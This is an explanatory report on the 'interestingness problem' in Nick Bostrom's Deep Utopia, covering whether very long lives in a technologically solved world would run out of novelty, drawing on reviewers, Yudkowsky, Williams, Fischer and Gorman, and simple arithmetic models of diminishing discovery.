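# The interestingness problem in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

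## What is the interestingness problem?

The interestingness problem is the worry that people who lived for thousands or millions of years in a world with no practical problems left might run out of interesting things to discover and experience. Their lives might then be worse, however pleasant they felt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), and he applies it to civilisations as well as to single lives. According to *Book review* (2024), on the blog Bayesian Investor, he spends many pages on whether long lifespans and astronomical populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting.

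In this debate, interestingness is the value a life or a world has through novelty, discovery, variety and significant change. It is separate from how good the life feels, so a life could be delightful throughout and still contain very little of it.

Bostrom was already well known for *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about what might happen if the development of artificial intelligence went wrong. *Deep Utopia* supposes instead that people build machines far more capable than themselves, govern them well and use them well. Unusually for a work of philosophy, the book has a fictional frame, in which an older Bostrom gives a week of lectures, students interrupt him, and a dean cuts the last lecture short. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) warns readers that Bostrom defends no central thesis and hedges on several key questions. Bostrom agrees that there is no central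 thesis. On a Clearer Thinking podcast episode, *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he described the book as an attempt to put readers in a position to think the questions through for themselves. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, adds that Bostrom sometimes has a student play devil's advocate. Because a remark in the book may be an idea that Bostrom is only testing, it is safer to treat most of what follows as suggestions than as his settled views.

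### The solved world

The book describes five kinds of utopia, building up to the hardest case, as Smith explains in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. A governance and culture utopia has better laws and customs, whatever its politics. A post-scarcity utopia has abundant resources, though people still have to work to put them to use. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to work. A post-instrumental utopia also frees people from chores that money cannot remove today. Smith points out that Bill Gates does not need a job but still has to brush his teeth. In a plastic utopia, people can also configure themselves however they like.

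The rest of this report uses four terms. Technological maturity is the condition in which a civilisation has developed nearly every technology that is physically possible and useful. A solved world is Bostrom's name for a technologically mature and well-governed world with no practical problems left for people to solve. Plasticity is the condition in which technology can reshape almost anything at will, including human bodies and minds. Autopotency, the power to change one's own mental states and character directly, is the part of plasticity that matters most for boredom.

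Even in a "solved" world, some desires would go unmet. In the Clearer Thinking episode, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, no amount of economic growth will satisfy them both. But their rivalry gives them no reason to go back to work, because machines would build the next yacht better and more cheaply than they could.

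The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that limits of this kind matter more than Bostrom allows. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that beings which copy themselves, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates will end up competing for finite energy and space, even if they spread outwards at close to the speed of light. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may have to reckon with "ten thousand other superintelligences with different plans". Everyone in such a world would have difficult things to strive for. Schwitzgebel guesses that futures without this competition would be unstable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, also finds it unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in full control for very long.

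Both are doubts about whether a solved world will ever exist. What a life in one would be worth is a separate question, and there is a reason to ask it even if the forecast is wrong. Hammerton quotes Bostrom's comparison of the thought experiment to a particle accelerator, in which extreme conditions expose "the elementary constituents of our values". In ordinary life a discovery is usually both interesting and useful, so it is hard to tell which of the two we prize. Imagining a discovery that is interesting but not useful lets us see whether we would still value it.

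Bostrom imagines the need for human effort disappearing in two steps. The first, shallow redundancy, is the loss of paid work. A translator replaced by an AI system is redundant in this sense, but still has good reason to get fit, learn the piano or cook for friends. In the second, deep redundancy, nothing requires human effort, not even leisure, learning or self-improvement. One example Hammerton takes from the book is exercise. If tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, nobody would need to run to get fit.

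Learning is the more serious loss for interestingness. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom describes what putting knowledge directly into a brain would involve. A machine would first have to read how the person's synapses, of which there may be trillions, are configured. It would then have to interpret what they encode and work out how to add the new knowledge without destroying what was already there or changing the personality too much. Finally, it would have to make the physical changes. Bostrom regards this as requiring mature superintelligence, which a solved world has. A person there could acquire a language without studying it, and the slow process of finding things out, which supplies much of the interest in an ordinary life, would become optional.

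### Boredom and boringness

The obvious reply is that this need not bother anyone. If people in a solved world are bored, they can use their autopotency to replace their boredom with fascination.

Bostrom accepts that neurotechnology could remove the feeling of boredom, but denies that this settles the matter. Boringness is a lack of interestingness in the life itself, and it may remain after the feeling has gone. Alexander states the worry more bluntly, saying that people in utopia might feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible".

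Bostrom's illustration is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) who lives as software and can rewrite his own tastes. In a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Complex Novelty*, Peer works in a shop beside a warehouse that holds 162,329 table legs, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Peer is not bored, yet most readers will feel that something has gone badly wrong with his life.

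Yudkowsky thinks the problem is that the latest table leg teaches Peer nothing that the previous 162,328 didn't, and that a mind which changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". On this account, removing boredom makes things worse, because boredom would have driven Peer out of the workshop. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among a few human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would mean losing most of the future's expected value.

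Few human beings, though, have led a life as varied as Peer's. He spent sixty-seven years on the structure and biochemistry of the brain, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, then contributed several new results to group theory, a branch of algebra, before he took up woodwork. New vocations arrive at random intervals from his "exoself", the software that manages his mind, and the next one is overdue. The exoself does part of what boredom used to do, since it moves him on to new pursuits, but it does so by chance, whether or not he has anything left to learn. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay took the table legs for an unlucky draw, not a sign that Peer had exhausted everything better. The case therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that a stretch of life can be boring while the person living it enjoys every minute. Whether a whole life must be boring in the same way depends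 on how many worthwhile pursuits there are.

Some people will deny even the narrow claim. If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, and Peer's are excellent, then Peer is doing well and our distaste doesn't show otherwise. Bostrom has some sympathy with this view. He told Clearer Thinking that pleasure might turn out to be the most important single thing in utopia, though he thinks other elements can be added to it. The disagreement is about whether a life can lack something that the person living it would never miss. For anyone who thinks it can't, the interestingness problem doesn't arise, and the only problem left is the technical one of how to produce good moods.

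### Interesting to whom?

"Interestingness" has at least three meanings, so it is understandable that the reviewer at Bayesian Investor finished *Deep Utopia* confused about which one to value.

A life can be interesting to the person who lives it. This kind of interest is a matter of absorption and curiosity, and Peer has plenty of both. Autopotency could supply this interest without limit.

A life can also be interesting by some objective standard, such as how much in it is new or how important its discoveries are. Peer's workshop fails by such a standard. But the result depends heavily on what the standard measures. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom concedes that his lectures will probably be less interesting than the toy xylophone his listeners received when they turned one. An infant progresses faster relative to what it already knows, so it has the more interesting life if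 the standard measures proportional change, but an adult does if it measures the absolute level reached. The result also depends on scale. According to *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book from the website ToSummarise, any one person can add almost nothing of interest to the world on the largest scale, but this does not matter on smaller scales.

A world can also be interesting to an onlooker without being good to live in. Bostrom writes that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people living through them, and that an uneventful, orderly future can be a great place to live (p. 152). *God mode is boring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example, an imaginary civilisation called Galactic Westeros that would make wonderful television. Trillions of people live there amid great houses, betrayals, wars and beautiful art born of struggle, but also amid slavery and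 a great deal of misery. The post also describes Pala, a small society in which people suffer little and still have relationships, growth and culture, so an interesting world need not be cruel.

It is easy to judge lives in utopia by how interesting they look to an onlooker without meaning to. Alexander complains that Bostrom includes no fiction set in his utopia, and Alexander doubts that he could write such a story himself, with characters whose lives look happy and meaningful from outside. He treats this as a fair test of the vision. It is a reasonable test of whether we can picture the place, but a weaker test of the lives in it, because stories thrive on danger and deprivation, and a good life can make a dull plot. The worry that remains even with autopotency is that a person's life might be objectively uninteresting, with nothing new or significant in it, whatever that person feels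 and whoever is watching.

### Where the value comes from

Bostrom lists four hypotheses about why people value an interesting life, apart from the pleasure it brings. One of them, the learning and exploration hypothesis, traces the value to "a kind of learning instinct and/or an exploration bias" (p. 230). According to this hypothesis, ancestors who sought out new information and varied challenges gained knowledge and skills that helped them survive and reproduce.

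If that is right, the drive would no longer serve its evolved purpose in a solved world, because machines would already hold the useful knowledge. That alone does not show that interestingness would lose its value. Parental love also evolved, and few parents would regard that as a reason to love their children less. Curious people never wanted to know how the stars shine for the sake of reproductive advantage, so they would still have their own reasons for wanting to know after that advantage disappeared. The hypothesis does weaken the case that our sense of the interesting detects some worth that novelty has in itself, since such a drive would have made novelty seem precious to our ancestors whether or not it had any worth beyond its uses.

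Bostrom calls values "intrinsified" when people first want something as a means and later want it for itself. For example, someone might take up running for their health and, after some years, love running for its own sake. Bostrom likens such values to motivational flywheels (p. 236), since a flywheel stores momentum and keeps turning after the engine stops. A runner could still love running after a pill made it useless for health, and people might likewise stay curious after human discoveries were no longer needed.

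Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports Bostrom's finding that many activities we think of as valuable in themselves have a large instrumental component, and lose their appeal once our presence no longer helps. This applies even to parenting. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, a parent who insists on doing it personally does the child some harm. Some of what we take for intrinsic value may therefore be usefulness that we have stopped noticing. We can't tell by reflection alone how much of the appeal of discovery is of this kind, because scientists who love their work mostly do it believing that nobody has the answer yet.

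Autopotency, the power to change one's own mind and body at will, makes the question practical. A person who could remove their love of discovery could no longer defend it as useful. They would have to want it for its own sake and keep wanting it for a very long time.

That last condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. Bostrom suggests on page 314 that the value of fulfilment may be satiable in a way that the value of interestingness is not. A value is satiable if there is a point at which a person has enough of it and more would add nothing. Someone who has done what they most wanted to do with their life might reach that point with fulfilment, and live on contentedly for another thousand years without losing it. Interestingness may have no such point, because last century's discoveries do not make this century interesting and a further discovery would always improve matters. If so,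 a person who cares about interestingness needs a fresh supply for as long as life lasts.

Bostrom told Bi that if human lives become extremely long, ignorance might become a scarce commodity, and people might prefer to leave some mysteries unsolved for hundreds or thousands of years, like bottles of champagne from a year of which few remain. Whether anyone would need to ration mysteries this way depends on how many there are.

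## Could a person or a civilisation run out of interesting things?

The worry needs one argument for a single person and another for a civilisation. Both versions below are reconstructions from passages that reviewers quote. For a person, the argument goes like this:

1. A year of life is interesting to the extent that it brings significant discoveries, experiences or changes that are new to the person.
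2. Any one person can have only so many highly significant ones, and tends to have them early.
3. So, after a while, each year tends to be less interesting than the years before it.
4. In a life of many thousands of years, nearly all the years are late ones.
5. So nearly all of a very long life would be fairly uninteresting.

Bostrom's comparison of his lectures with a one-year-old's toy xylophone illustrates the second premise. He expects a long-lived person to meet "diminishing returns quite quickly", after which "successive life years bring less and less interestingness" (p. 253). The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson quotes this passage in a 2024 review on steve.blog.

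Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* explains why returns might diminish. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn several general ideas by solving one, such as the "macro", a sequence of moves that changes a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but the solver can't learn those ideas again, and seems unlikely to learn anything as fundamental even from a four-dimensional cube. Learning is fun, Yudkowsky writes, "but it uses up fun". The deepest insights use up the most fun because they make many later problems easier.

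But learning also brings new problems within reach. Yudkowsky points out that inventing group theory is easier for someone who has already solved the Rubik's Cube. So a person's supply of problems that are neither trivial nor impossible could grow for a long time before it shrank.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom warns against treating nostalgia for childhood as evidence that the best discoveries come early. Adults may miss being looked after and being able to play all day, and naivety may have been good for them mainly because it shielded them from harsh realities. Bostrom also writes that whatever understanding of the world the years bring "tends to come late, often too late" (page 259, also quoted by Jurvetson), which counts against the second premise. If he is right, some significant discoveries come near the end of an ordinary life, and people who stayed healthy for another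 few centuries would have time to use them. The premise is more plausible for a life of ten thousand years than for one of a hundred.

For a civilisation, the argument is slightly different:

1. A period of history is objectively interesting to the extent that important discoveries and changes happen in it.
2. Only so many highly important discoveries are possible, and superintelligent machines would make most of them quickly.
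3. A solved world could last far longer than this burst of discovery.
4. So most of its history would be fairly uninteresting.

Bostrom predicts that objective interestingness "will probably peak around the development of machine superintelligence" (p. 265). It might then stay at unprecedented levels for a decade or so, depending on how quickly the machines improve, before gradually falling far below even the more stagnant periods of the past. He reasons that people or machines may by then have made the most important discoveries. Jurvetson, who quotes the forecast, believes it is "patently false".

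Either argument could succeed without the other. A child born a million years after the peak could still find out why the sky is blue, so a civilisation with nothing important left to discover could be full of people making discoveries of their own. Conversely, the only science left might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter to interpret the results, as Alexander imagines. Such discoveries would keep the civilisation's history interesting but might do very little for the people living through it.

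### A falling average and a finite stock

"Running out" can mean that each year brings fewer interesting things than the last, or that no life can contain more than a fixed total of them. A simple arithmetic model shows the difference, though it is only an illustration and isn't Bostrom's.

Suppose year *k* of a life yields discoveries worth 1/*k* units, so the first year yields 1, the second 1/2 and the hundredth 1/100. Or suppose year *k* yields 1/*k*², so the hundredth year yields only 1/10,000.

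| | Year *k* yields 1/*k* | Year *k* yields 1/*k*² |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 years | 5.19 | 1.635 |
| Next 9,900 years | 4.60 | 0.010 |
| Total if life never ends | No ceiling | 1.645 |

In both cases the later years add little. With 1/*k*, the 9,900 years after the first century yield less in total than that century did. But the total grows without limit as the person lives longer, and would reach double the first century's total after about 18,000 years. With 1/*k*², the total is finite, and the first century accounts for more than 99% of it.

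Someone living through either decline would find each year less interesting than the last, so a decline is not evidence that the stock is finite. Even an endless stock might not help much. If the total is what matters, living longer is always better in the 1/*k* case. But if a good year needs some minimum of interest, both lives eventually fall below it permanently. With a minimum of 0.01 units, the 1/*k* life falls below it after year 100 and the 1/*k*² life after year 10. The argument about a single person needs only a falling yield, so showing that there will always be something left to discover is not enough to refute it.

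The statistics of record-setting give some reason to take the 1/*k* pattern seriously. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) explains that if random draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one beats all *K* before it is about 1/*K*. His example is the chance of a record temperature in Palo Alto after *K* days of observations.

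The same reasoning applies to a life in which the best discovery of each year varies at random, with no trend. Year *k* has a one in *k* chance of containing the best discovery so far, so the person can expect about five such records in the first century and fewer than five in the next 9,900 years. A typical late year is as good as a typical early one, and records become rare only because the standard keeps rising. This life becomes very dull if an interesting year has to surpass everything before it, but not if the year only has to contain something new and good.

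### Combinations without end

Jurvetson disputes that there is any upper bound. He argues that every idea recombines earlier ones, and that the number of possible "idea pairings grows exponentially (Reed's Law)".

His mathematics needs a correction, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas, not exponentially. Twenty ideas make 190 pairs. Reed's law, which is about the value of networks, counts all the groups that members could form, whatever their size. Twenty ideas have 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million, and each additional idea doubles the number. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since ideas can combine in threes and fours as well as in pairs. But a fixed list of twenty ideas still has only about a million combinations. The supply is endless only if combinations become ingredients for new ones, as the printing press did after Gutenberg combined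 movable type, paper, ink and a wine press.

But even if the number of combinations is vast, few of them may be important. Jones repeats a story about a seminar where Paul Romer presented such calculations. The economist George Akerlof agreed that the number was huge, but asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

Jones's model makes Akerlof's point precise. He treats each combination as a recipe whose quality is a random draw, and he assumes that only the best recipe matters. If the distribution has a thin tail, extremely good recipes are extremely rare. For a standard distribution of this kind, the quality of the best recipe grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes. Since *N* ingredients make 2^*N* recipes, the quality of the best one grows in proportion to *N*. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 multiplies the number of recipes by about a million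 but only doubles the quality of the best one. With a fat tail, outstanding recipes are less rare, and the quality of the best one grows exponentially with the number of ingredients.

So whether Jurvetson is right depends on the shape of the tail and on how fast the ingredients accumulate. Jones's main result is optimistic. Even with a thin tail, the best recipe improves exponentially if the number of ingredients grows exponentially. But in his model the ingredients multiply because the number of researchers keeps growing, and a civilisation with finite energy and space could not keep adding researchers forever.

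Jones also finds some evidence that we face a thin tail. With a thin tail, each new idea is a small improvement on what came before, so steady economic growth requires a growing number of valuable ideas each year, whereas with a fat tail a constant number would be enough. He reports that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. This counts slightly against Jurvetson's view, because it suggests that progress already depends on a growing number of smaller steps. The evidence is weak because Jones is measuring productivity, and a discovery about the origin of the universe might be among the most interesting ever made without raising productivity at all.

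### Surprises and new problems

Jurvetson's second argument is that some processes are "computationally irreducible". As Stephen Wolfram explains in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), this means that even if we know all the rules a system follows, there may be no way to find out what it will do except to run it step by step. In 1981 he ran every rule of a certain simple kind on a computer, expecting simple behaviour, but one of them, rule 30, behaved in a way he had never imagined it could. He concludes that neither people nor AI will ever finish science, and that there will always be "more to discover".

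This is a good reason to think that a solved world would still contain surprises, but a weaker reason to think that they would be interesting. Nobody can predict the results of a million coin tosses without tossing the coin, and the sequence will almost certainly be new, but most people would find it dull to watch.

Wolfram raises a related difficulty. Science has mostly concentrated on the parts of the world that allow shortcuts, and he asks whether those might be all we ever want to know about. One of his answers is that we often can't avoid the harder questions. That is true now, because people have to deal with diseases and storms whether or not they find them interesting. In a solved world, machines would deal with them, and people could ignore any question that bored them. Wolfram's other answer holds up better there. He thinks every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets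 where shortcuts exist, so there would always be more regularities to find, although the later ones might be less important than the earlier ones.

The writer Calum Chace argues instead from history, in which he says every challenge we solved revealed several new ones. He strongly suspects that this will continue, though he grants that the past is an unreliable guide. Mapping the coasts of Africa and South America, for example, let people ask why the two seemed to fit together, and the answer turned out to be that continents move. But Bostrom's forecast is about the importance of new problems rather than their number. Chace prefers Kevin Kelly's "protopia", a world that is already very good and gets a little better every day. A world could do that forever while improving by less each year, just as the total in the 1/*k* model rises without limit.

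Both critics also assume that the solved world is more complete than it has to be. Jurvetson describes technological maturity as the point at which everything that can be invented or discovered has been, and Chace describes it as the resolution of all significant scientific problems. But a civilisation could have nearly every useful technology and still have a great deal of mathematics, history and art ahead of it. This makes the solved world more plausible than they allow, and it also means that reaching the end of useful technology would not by itself exhaust interesting discoveries.

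### Timeless truths and changing patterns

The worry is about running out of truths worth a person's time, since arithmetic alone contains infinitely many truths. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who has collected all the deep insights and then all the shallow ones, and who has only facts such as 845 times 109 being 92,105 left to enjoy.

Yudkowsky offers one reason to hope that even deep truths are inexhaustible. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a short table of rules, and the Busy Beaver problem asks for the largest number of steps that a machine with *N* states can run before it stops. The answer is 107 for four states and 47,176,870 for five. No single program can find the answer for every *N*, and he takes this to suggest that the record-holding machines keep doing something new that nobody could have learned from the earlier ones. He calls the argument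 suggestive rather than conclusive, and he expects some readers to object that studying slightly larger Turing machines forever doesn't sound like an adventure. One commenter could not see why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem would be any better than making another of Peer's table legs.

Bostrom looks for an endless supply in things that keep changing. On page 415, which Jurvetson quotes with approval, Bostrom distinguishes "fundamental timeless conditions" from "continually changing patterns in the world". The laws of physics are timeless, and once someone has discovered them, nobody else can be the first to do so. The life of a city changes, so a historian or a novelist who studies it will have new material every year. The passage is about sources of meaning, and Bostrom concedes in it that people who drew meaning from representing changing patterns would have "better prospects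 of never running out of material".

The concession matters because a steady supply of changes could stop the yearly yield from falling towards zero. How much it helps depends on how significant the changes are. If a solved world is as uneventful after its peak as Bostrom forecasts, its historians will always have something to write about, but perhaps not much that is important. As for art, Alexander reports that machines could produce new works faster than anyone could get through them, but that Bostrom is unsure whether a life of a billion years would exhaust the space of possible art.

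The second difficulty Bostrom raises is that other minds and mechanisms would discover these truths and patterns far more efficiently than we could. An endless supply of material would not solve this, because a machine could write a better history of the whole city before a human historian had read the first archive.

How bad this is depends on what people want from discovery. Those who want to add to what is known would lose nearly all their opportunities, but those who want to understand something for themselves would lose much less. Yudkowsky learned about macros from a Rubik's Cube as a child, and it made no difference to him that other people already had the idea. The second difficulty also doesn't show that a civilisation would become uninteresting, since the machines' discoveries would be part of its history. Hanson writes in *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia* that he is far more interested in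 what vastly more capable creatures would do than in what someone like him might do among them.

### Saving mysteries for later

Bostrom suggested to Bi that if the stock of mysteries is limited, people could use it more slowly and save some, like champagne. This fits how he has chosen his own work. He has long thought that philosophy has a deadline, after which superintelligent AI or cognitively enhanced humans would make present efforts obsolete. He therefore concentrates on questions where it might matter whether we have the answer now or in a few hundred years, and leaves the eternal ones for later.

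Saving mysteries for later spreads them out without adding to their number. A person with a hundred great mysteries could solve one a year for a century, or one a century for ten thousand years. Either way, the person solves a hundred over the ten thousand years, an average of one per century. But waiting leaves something to look forward to in every century, instead of 9,900 years with nothing left. That is an improvement for anyone who minds long empty stretches more than a low average.

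Waiting would also do less harm in a solved world than it does now. Today, people die when a medical discovery is delayed, but where machines already hold the useful knowledge, one person's ignorance harms nobody. The machines could hold the answer for thousands of years while the person declined to ask, and each newborn would start with every discovery still to make. A civilisation would find it much harder to save its mysteries, since its collective ignorance would end once a single person or machine found the answer.

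Some discoveries can't be saved for later. A one-year-old can't decide to put off finding out that a xylophone makes sounds. Yudkowsky notes that some insights are impossible without earlier ones, so a person who saved too many of the basic ideas would never reach the problems that depend on them. Someone who rationed themselves to one discovery a century would also still need something to do in the other ninety-nine years.

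## Can repetition and artificial purpose fill a very long life?

Interesting discoveries may become rarer as a life goes on, but good lives have never consisted only of discoveries. People enjoy some things as much the thousandth time as the first, and they work hard at goals that nobody needs them to reach, such as finishing a marathon. Bostrom thinks people could keep doing both in a solved world, and neither requires them to alter their minds.

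### Another cup of tea

In a passage that Alexander quotes in his *Book review*, Bostrom allows that a reader might exhaust everything interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. He contrasts this with tea, which never offers anything as intense as a sudden insight into human nature but can be enjoyed again and again. A person's 162,330th cup, on their 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one they drank a century earlier.

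That works out at a little over two cups a day from birth. The total is also one more than the number of table legs in Peer's warehouse, which looks like a deliberate joke. If novelty is the standard, the next cup of tea is no better than the next table leg. But Peer's table legs take up his whole day, while tea takes ten minutes. Alexander imagines a British aristocrat who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks the dog, plays snooker, reads Jane Austen by the fire and goes to bed. His life isn't fascinating, but he is probably happy, and nobody would compare him to someone who gets bliss from a wire in the brain.

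Adding a renewable good to the 1/*k* model shows how much such a good could contribute. Suppose year *k* still brings discoveries worth 1/*k* units, but every year also brings tea worth 0.01 units. In the first year, the discoveries are worth a hundred times as much as the tea. In year 100, that year's discoveries and tea are worth the same. After about 715 years, the tea has contributed more in total, and by year 10,000 it has supplied 100 units and the discoveries fewer than ten.

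This assumes that we can add the two values together, but Bostrom distinguishes them, writing of the "interestingness value" of Shakespeare and the "enjoyment value" of tea. If they are separate, late years can be as pleasant as early ones while still becoming less interesting. Tea would make that decline easier to accept but wouldn't slow it. Whether that is enough depends on how to weigh the two values against each other, which Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't explain.

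### The kaleidoscope

Bostrom also doubts that a life that had stopped developing would have to be monotonous. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, which keeps forming new patterns although its rules and limits never change. He concedes sameness at one level but sees "inexhaustible richness and novelty at other levels".

The rules of bridge stay the same, yet people play for decades without feeling stuck. A player can receive any of about 635 billion hands, so seeing them all at thirty a day would take roughly 58 million years, even if none came up twice. But most of those hands teach an experienced player nothing, much as a second Rubik's Cube teaches less than the first.

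Whether kaleidoscopic variety is the novelty people wanted depends on why they wanted it. It would satisfy someone who wants a fresh situation each day but disappoint someone who wants to keep finding things that change how they understand the world, because the deepest facts in a kaleidoscope are its rules, and those never change. Bostrom offers the image in answer to the question of how *objectively* boring stagnation would be, and it is only partly successful. It makes stagnation look much less dreary than Peer's workshop does, but it provides only the shallower kind of novelty.

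### Williams and Fischer on immortality

Philosophers were arguing about repetition in endless lives half a century before *Deep Utopia*, mostly in response to Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who has changed her name several times but always kept the initials EM. Her father gave her an elixir of life, and she has been 42 for three centuries. She is now bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses more of the elixir and dies.

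Williams thinks any human being who lived forever would face a dilemma, so EM's boredom was not just bad luck. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have had every kind of experience that could mean something to a person like her, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to prevent this, her later projects may mean nothing to the woman who wanted to live on.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams sets the standard too high. Williams writes as if an endless life needed a single activity that would hold a person's attention at every moment. But an endless life could mix friendship, family, art, exercise and intellectual work, as ordinary lives do. Ordinary lives also contain long stretches of boredom and even pain, and we still think them worth living, so Fischer asks why an endless life should have to be uniformly satisfying.

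Fischer's best-known argument distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A self-exhausting pleasure leaves a person with no desire to repeat it. For example, someone who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney, in California, to prove that they can overcome the fear, feel deeply satisfied at the top, and never want to climb a mountain again. A repeatable pleasure is one that a person can find completely satisfying and still want again later. Fischer's own example is listening to Bach's second partita for solo violin. Repeatable pleasures need spacing, since anyone would tire of eating lobster three times a day. But with enough of them, suitably spaced, Fischer sees no reason why an endless life must become boring.

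Fischer replies to the other half of the dilemma that people already look forward to lives in which they will have changed. Someone who thrives in Manhattan may expect to prefer warmth and quiet in old age, and doesn't regard that future as worse than death. Fischer thinks such a change is acceptable if it results from reflecting on one's own experience, but not if it results from brainwashing.

Bostrom's tea is a repeatable pleasure in this sense, so Fischer's argument supports him. But Fischer is answering Williams, who is concerned with boredom and the loss of any reason to go on living. Bostrom's worry about boringness is different. Even if Fischer would never tire of the partita, his ten-thousandth hearing might add nothing new to his life.

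August Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, doubts that repeatable pleasures would prevent even boredom. Gorman argues that boredom depends on whether there is anything to do that seems interesting and worthwhile, not on whether pleasant activities are available. Someone who watches a favourite film five times in a row will be bored, but may love it again in a few months. By the hundredth viewing, they may have exhausted everything in it that they could care about. Gorman fears that the same might happen with life as a whole, and that the resulting boredom would spoil the simple pleasures too.

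If Gorman is right, the tea in the arithmetic model can't be worth a steady 0.01 units whatever happens to the discoveries, because a person who had lost interest in everything would stop enjoying tea. This is a serious objection to relying on repetition alone, at least for minds like ours. It is less serious if interest only becomes scarcer, since people who make few discoveries in middle age don't usually stop enjoying their food.

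Later replies to Williams examine the psychology of boredom more closely. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a lasting condition. A tedious lecture can bore anyone without causing the lasting boredom that EM suffers. Even if every pursuit in an endless life became tedious at some point, the person would not necessarily end up bored with everything.

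Bruckner (2012), in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, relies on three facts about people: they forget things and can enjoy them afresh, their satisfied desires often return after a while, and they keep inventing new pursuits and ways of life. Gorman answers the first and third. Forgetting is selective, so people tend to remember the day they graduated but not an ordinary day a week or two later, and the pursuits that interested us most may be the ones we are least able to forget. New pursuits may not help either, because people can't always make themselves care. Someone may want to love opera for their grandmother's sake, go many times, and never take to it. A long life is limited by the number of pursuits that could interest the particular person living it, which may be far smaller than the number that exist.

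Gorman concludes that some people might be able to live forever without fatal boredom, but that nobody is in a good position to know whether they could. That seems right, and it is enough to defeat Williams's claim that boredom is inevitable. The uncertainty would matter less in a solved world than in Gorman's discussion of whether to take an elixir, because people could live for a few thousand years and see how it went.

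### Golf and Everest

Drinking tea and listening to Bach leave people with little to strive for, so Bostrom does not rely on pleasure alone. The Independent reports that he proposes "five rings of defence" against futility, which he explained to Clearer Thinking. The first is pleasure. The second is rich experience, such as appreciating beauty or understanding deep truths, which gives the pleasure something to be about. He notes that some traditional ideas of heaven, in which people contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result, include only these two. The third is activities worth doing for their own sake, the fourth is artificial purposes that give those activities a goal, and the fifth is social and cultural ties.

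Artificial purpose is meant to give people a reason to make an effort even in a condition of deep redundancy. Bostrom's example is golf. A golfer adopts the goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, which nobody needs done, and accepts a rule that only a club may move the ball. Because this rule is part of the goal, carrying the ball to the hole by hand would fail to achieve it, and so would using a machine that could drop a ball into all eighteen holes in a second.

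The same reasoning applies to harder projects. Alexander points out that people can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, but climbers don't feel this makes their efforts pointless. In a solved world, tiny robots could carry anyone to the summit, and people could still choose to climb. According to Hammerton, Bostrom also expects AI systems to design challenges that make full use of people's enhanced abilities.

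This is a good answer to the charge that all effort would be pointless, but Fischer's distinction shows that it doesn't guarantee that worthwhile effort will never run out. He suspects that many pleasures of achievement, such as winning a race or a prize, are self-exhausting, as the Mount Whitney climb was. Someone who climbed Everest to prove they could will need a new goal afterwards, whereas a golfer may want to play another round every week for centuries.

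### Purposes from other people

Bostrom accepts that some people will regard goals like these as fake, since nothing depends on whether the ball goes in. He suggests that other people could supply more natural ones. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to climb a mountain by her own effort. Anna then has a reason to climb that she didn't make up, and no machine can do it for her. Arena Magazine calls this a "gift of purpose".

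Alexander finds such solutions "a little gimmicky". In the version he describes, Ben would pledge to be sad unless Anna climbs Everest, using technology if he couldn't make himself sad without it. Anna would then climb to rescue him from a misery he took on to give her a purpose. Ben would agree because it gives him a purpose too.

The objection is sound. The scheme is coherent, since the climb really does help Ben once he is sad, but there is a much easier way to help him. Ben could withdraw his pledge, and in a world with autopotency he could stop feeling sad whenever he liked. The climb is necessary only if both of them agree not to use that shortcut, just as golfers agree not to carry the ball, so the seemingly natural purpose is another game with rules.

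Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the bare case of two people is "a bit hokey", and he puts more weight on shared traditions. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept its tradition going. The host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding guest who may deliver an excellent speech but still let the couple down by having an AI write it. Bostrom thinks many such reasons for action already exist, but we overlook them, as we miss the stars in daylight, because we are busy with pain, injustice and earning a living. In a solved world, people could give more weight to honouring their ancestors or to the beauty of the way they live.

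These purposes are not gimmicks, because nobody starts a tradition or gets married to keep other people busy. Alexander's example is a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do. But traditions are a poor source of interestingness, since a ritual is valuable partly because people perform it in much the same way each time. A family that remembers its grandmother every year for ten thousand years is doing something meaningful but not new.

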